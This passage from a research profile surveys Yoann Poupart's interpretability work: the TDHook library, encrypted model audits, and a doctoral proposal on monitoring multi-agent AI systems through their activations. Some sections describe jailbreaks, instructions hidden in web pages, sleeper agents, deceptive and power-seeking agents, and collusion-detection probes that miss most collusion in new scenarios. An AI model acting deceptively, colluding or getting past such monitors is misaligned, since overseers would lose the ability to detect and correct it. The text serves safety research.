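The second example is closer to the problem that motivated the library. Poupart used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train an agent to balance a double pendulum, two linked poles on a moving cart. The agent has a policy network and a value network, each with six hidden layers of 32 units. TorchRL, the toolkit Poupart used for training, packages the two networks together, and TDHook can wrap the whole package.

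Poupart then trained a linear probe on each layer of both networks to predict the agent's action, and compared the results with a probe on the raw observations. As expected, the policy's layers held the most information about the action. The value network doesn't output actions, but probes on some of its layers still predicted them better than the probe on the raw observations. One plausible reason is that both networks need to compute similar things about the pendulum, such as which way it is falling.

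The probes did worse in the policy network's last layers, which Poupart attributes to compression and to the agent picking its actions partly at random. In the value network's last layers, the probe fitted its training data but failed on new data. The experiment covers one agent on one task and does not test whether either network uses the information the probes detected. It is more useful as a demonstration that TDHook can handle an agent made of two networks.

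### Benchmarks, releases and users

Poupart compared TDHook with four other libraries by taking the introductory task from each one's documentation and writing a TDHook version of it. Each comparison included more than a hundred variations in settings such as model size and the number of inputs processed together. Using tasks from the other libraries' documentation makes the comparison fairer, although Poupart wrote all the TDHook versions and knew that library best.

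TDHook showed its clearest gain over captum, running integrated gradients up to twice as fast on both CPUs and GPUs when there were several outputs to explain. Captum is slower because it handles outputs one number at a time, but it is optimised to use less memory. TDHook also takes up roughly half as much disk space as transformer_lens, a popular library for language models, partly because its only dependencies are PyTorch and TensorDict.

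TDHook is the only library in the paper's comparison table with every listed capability, but Poupart says the capabilities were chosen to highlight TDHook's strengths. Poupart recommends captum to people who want the widest choice of attribution methods and transformer_lens to those who study only language models.

PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, lists four releases of TDHook between August 2025 and April 2026, and version 0.3.0 followed in September 2026. That version's new benchmarks check TDHook's results against those of other libraries, then record time and memory. Poupart does not claim that they reproduce the paper's measurements, so the paper's speed and size figures apply to the first version.

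TDHook shows little sign of outside use so far. Poupart's own lczerolens supports it, and a library called XDRL uses it to observe and change the networks inside TorchRL agents. XDRL's documentation lists no author, so XDRL may also be Poupart's.

The *Yoann Poupart* profile on Hugging Face lists recent updates to a model called luxseq-base and a dataset called trajectories, both under the name LuxWorld. Neither has a description. Judging by the names, the model may be trained on recorded games from Lux AI, a programming competition in which teams of agents compete for resources.

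## Views on AI safety and doctoral work on systems of several agents

In November 2023, about a year after the ML for Good bootcamp, Poupart published the essay "My Approach to AI Safety". Poupart thinks that near-term problems with AI, if left unsolved, will greatly complicate alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Poupart also expects interpretability to be the best tool for monitoring and controlling AI, and therefore pursues it through both research and entrepreneurship.

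Some people in AI safety rate interpretability less highly. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël criticised the usual accounts of how it would reduce risk. Charbel-Raphaël later became more optimistic about its progress, mainly because of sparse autoencoders.

Poupart writes on the website's About page that misuse is the primary concern and that safety is falling further and further behind capabilities. Interpretability is poorly suited to addressing misuse. If someone gets a model to write malicious software, the model has done what its user wanted, and explaining its activations does not stop the user. Interpretability could still help an outside auditor check what a model can do, but only if the company that owns the model allows it.

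### Audits on encrypted data

Poupart took up the problem of access in October 2024, after the hackathon on privacy-preserving AI. *FHE for Open Model Audits* (2024) is about fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which lets a computer compute on encrypted data without decrypting it.

As a toy example, suppose that encrypting a number means multiplying it by a secret key, 7, so 2 becomes 14 and 3 becomes 21. Someone without the key can add these to get 35, and the key holder can divide by 7 to get the right answer, 5. This cipher is easy to break and does not work for multiplication. A fully homomorphic scheme is secure and handles both addition and multiplication, which, with some extra techniques, is enough to run a neural network.

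Poupart's first application is benchmark testing. A test is only fair if the model has not trained on the questions, and companies collect so much of the web that published questions often end up in the training data. Even if evaluators don't publish the questions, they have to send them to the company, which could save them. Poupart suggests encrypting the test set and running the evaluation in public, so that the company cannot read the questions its model answers.

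A stricter version also hides which questions the model got wrong. The company and the evaluator each hold part of the decryption key. A program computes the accuracy from the encrypted answers, and the two sides combine their parts to decrypt only the final score. Poupart calls this impractical because every model requires a new key and a fresh encryption of the test set.

Poupart adds a regulator to approve the test set, because encryption does not guarantee that the questions are good. The law would require companies to obtain a certificate, and they would pay the evaluator for it. Poupart admits that some companies would rather pay a fine, but does not discuss the conflict of interest in having companies pay the body that certifies them.

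An audit could also use interpretability methods that need only inputs and outputs. One is occlusion, which removes part of the input and records how the output changes. Another uses Shapley values, from game theory, to credit each part of the input with the average difference it makes when added to different combinations of the other parts. Most of Poupart's own research depends on access to activations, but the scheme leaves out methods that read them. Revealing activations would make a model much easier to copy, and a company that ran the methods itself could tamper with the results.

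Poupart, a self-described beginner in encryption, acknowledges that FHE is slow and that interpretability often takes many runs. Speed is still a serious obstacle. In *updates on heir homomorphic encryption* (2026), a fraud-detection network with three layers and fewer than 20,000 weights takes two seconds to process one encrypted input. Large language models have billions of weights. Even on this small network, an occlusion study with 1,000 variations would take over half an hour.

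Others have pursued the same aim by different means. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) also argues for protecting both auditors and model owners. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, uses trusted execution environments, which are sealed parts of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into. This should be much faster than computing on encrypted data, but both sides have to trust the hardware. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports an evaluation of the kind Poupart wanted, in which neither side has to reveal its secrets.

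### The doctoral proposal

Poupart's doctoral research assumes access to the agents' activations. In the proposal, Poupart and Maudet consider agents trained by reinforcement learning and agents built from language models, which people can combine into complex systems without further training. Even a single capable agent can reach more situations than a human supervisor could check. When several agents interact, the group may also behave in ways that are hard to predict from its members.

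The proposal lists several ways such systems can fail. One is a jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to ignore its safety training. Attackers have more ways into a system of several agents, since they can use one agent to manipulate another. They can also hide instructions in a web page that an agent will later read.

An agent is deceptive if it pursues one goal while appearing to pursue another. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents" whose deceptive behaviour survived safety training. The proposal also covers power-seeking, which can arise without hostile intent. Having more options helps with most goals, so an agent may acquire access or resources that nobody told it to.

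Poupart and Maudet want to monitor agents by reading their activations. Concepts such as truth often correspond to a direction in a network's activations, as do the chess concepts that Schut and colleagues found. A program could score every agent along that direction at once, without a person reading all the messages. It could then shift an agent's activations along the same direction to change its behaviour.

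Poupart and Maudet also hope to attach logical rules to these concepts. For instance, a rule might stop one agent from acting on a message if the sender's activations suggest the message is false. They think this could provide stronger safety guarantees, but such a rule is only as reliable as the score it uses.

The proposal sets misuse and fairness aside in a footnote because they might belong to ethics and governance. The thesis therefore does not directly address misuse, which Poupart calls the primary concern. Its subject still overlaps with misuse, since people who want to misuse a model often start by jailbreaking it.

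### Direct interpretability

In the first paper from the doctorate, Poupart and colleagues focus on agents trained by reinforcement learning. They presented the paper in 2025 at workshops of AAMAS, a major conference on multi-agent systems, and EGC, a French conference on extracting knowledge from data.

They define direct interpretability as methods that draw explanations from a trained network itself. Examples include attribution, activation patching and sparse autoencoders. The main alternative is to build agents that people can read from the start, for example as decision trees, which are series of simple questions that lead to an action. Researchers can also train a network first and then fit a decision tree that imitates it.

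The argument for direct methods is mostly practical. Redesigning an existing agent means retraining it, and Poupart and colleagues think that readable designs often perform worse and struggle with many agents or complex tasks. The paper reports no experiments. It lists 14 problems in multi-agent reinforcement learning that direct methods might help solve: four about single agents, five about groups and five about training.

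One of the single-agent problems is how to change an agent's behaviour without retraining it. Suppose a warehouse robot keeps blocking a narrow aisle. A researcher could record its activations when it blocks the aisle and when it does not, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction v linked to blocking. While the robot is running, the researcher then replaces its activations h with

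h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in MADRL*, the slides for the paper, point out that this is reversible. The network's weights stay the same, so setting α to zero restores the old behaviour. However, v captures anything that differs between the two sets of recordings, and the change could affect more than blocking.

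One problem with groups of agents is identifying which of them form a team. Training a separate network for every agent takes a lot of computation, but a single shared network may work poorly for agents with different roles. Earlier researchers grouped agents with similar internal representations and let each group share a network. Poupart and colleagues suggest updating the groups during training, using the weights of the mixing network in QMIX, a common training method. The mixing network combines the agents' individual value estimates into one for the whole team.

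Suppose, with invented numbers, that four agents have the mixing weights (4, 0, 2), (2, 0, 1), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 6, 0). The first two are multiples of one pattern and the last two are multiples of another, which suggests two teams. Non-negative matrix factorisation finds such patterns in larger, messier tables. But the weights describe how each agent's estimate affects the team's total, and two agents could have similar weights while doing different jobs.

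The training example concerns which experiences an agent should learn from. Reinforcement learning often stores past experiences and replays the most useful ones. For agents that see images, earlier work used attribution to find the pixels that matter to a decision, then trained the agent to give consistent outputs when it relies on those pixels. Poupart and colleagues propose scoring importance across several agents' inputs to find moments that are critical for all of them. In a football simulation, a pass might matter to both the passer and the receiver, and so deserve more replays than a moment that matters to only one of them. A misleading attribution method could cause the agents to train on the wrong moments.

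Poupart does not seem to have published a test of any of these ideas. In July 2025, Poupart posted a guide to training groups of agents on a computing cluster, which may be preparation for such a test. In the newest paper, Poupart presents TDHook, software for the analysis, but the paper's reinforcement-learning examples each involve a single agent.

### The case for readable designs

Poupart and colleagues accept several objections to direct methods. Attribution maps can be misleading, and some look convincing even when they reveal little about what the network learned. An explanation may also account for a past decision without helping to predict the next one. And since nobody has a correct explanation to compare with, a method's quality is hard to measure. They call for standard evaluations, including tests in situations unlike those used to develop the method.

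In the slides, they list provable safety as an advantage of readable designs. This is too strong as a general claim, since a decision tree can be readable and still dangerous. But a researcher can check every path through a small tree, which is impossible with a large neural network.

A recent system, ELV, also suggests that agents can be readable without performing worse. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) present it in *Escaping Local Views*, where they object that explanations produced after training are approximate, can take a lot of computation and may be wrong. Each ELV agent condenses what it has seen and done into a small set of concepts, and estimates the value of its actions from those. The researchers tested ELV on StarCraft battles and a food-gathering game, keeping QMIX's mixing network and replacing only the part that evaluates each agent's actions. ELV did better than ordinary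 QMIX on both, and won more than 90% of battles on one of the hardest maps.

But ELV is less readable than a decision tree because the concepts it learns have no names. Sun and colleagues interpret them by measuring how strongly each concept affects the reconstruction of different parts of an agent's observation. In one battle, they linked a concept to a particular enemy unit. Because this attribution method is applied after training, ELV still depends partly on direct interpretability. Complex maps also needed more concepts, as eight were too few and 24 worked better. This partly supports Poupart's worry about scale, since a longer list of unnamed concepts is harder to read.

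### What other researchers have found

Another approach explains what agents do without examining the inside of their networks. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) record which agents complete which tasks and draw a diagram of the order. If the agents always finish task A before task C, an arrow connects the two tasks. If the order is unclear, the explanation uses the word "may". For nine search-and-rescue agents with seven tasks, the diagrams had eight nodes, compared with 534 for an adapted single-agent method.

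They then tested whether people could use the results. Twenty participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the older method. In a second study, 21 participants also predicted behaviour better from the new explanations. Both studies were small and recruited young adults from university mailing lists, but they measured predictive power, which Poupart and colleagues think direct methods lack. But in a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, all 153 conditions in the explanations were uncertain. An agent's record of completed tasks also may not reveal a hidden goal, and finding such goals is one of the main reasons for reading activations.

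*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) addresses the training problems on Poupart's list. It uses metrics based on logical rules to track how one or more agents learn.

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a direct method, sparse autoencoders, to study how groups of language-model agents changed during training. In two user studies, they found that even features that seemed interesting and helpful could be worse than useless to people. But some of the hypotheses they drew from the features had predictive value, and adding findings to an untrained agent's instructions raised its score by 14.2%. So the low predictive power that Poupart and colleagues warned about is a real problem, but not for every feature.

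The work closest to the doctoral proposal is *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), which is about detecting agents that secretly cooperate. A probe scores each agent's activations, and a calculation then combines the scores into a group score. The best calculation depends on the kind of collusion. Taking the highest score can expose one agent with a strong signal, while adding the scores may work better if many agents each have a weak one. No calculation was best across all the models and tasks.

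The probes were much less reliable in new kinds of scenario. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, a re-examination from November 2026, reproduced a perfect score on the main test. In the unfamiliar scenarios, however, the best methods caught only 17–23% of collusion cases at a threshold meant to raise false alarms in 1% of honest ones. Even that figure is uncertain, because each set had at most 36 honest cases and a single false alarm would already be a rate of nearly 3%.

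A monitor might use several probes, each trained on a different kind of situation. Wang (2026), in *Gluing Explanations in Projective Interpretability*, a talk to LIP6's multi-agent team, shows that such explanations may not fit together. Checking them in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose three explanations give outputs at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and a combined explanation may differ from each by at most 0.55. The midpoint between any two corners is close enough to both, at a distance of 0.5, but no point is close enough to all three, since even the centre is about 0.58 from each. The number of explanations that researchers must check together grows with the number of values in the output. Wang leaves open how often such conflicts occur in real networks.

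Poupart and Maudet proposed controlling agents as well as detecting problems. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) argues that current methods rarely turn understanding into action. Barez proposes a system in which experts in other fields could question a model and order specific corrections without knowing how it works inside.
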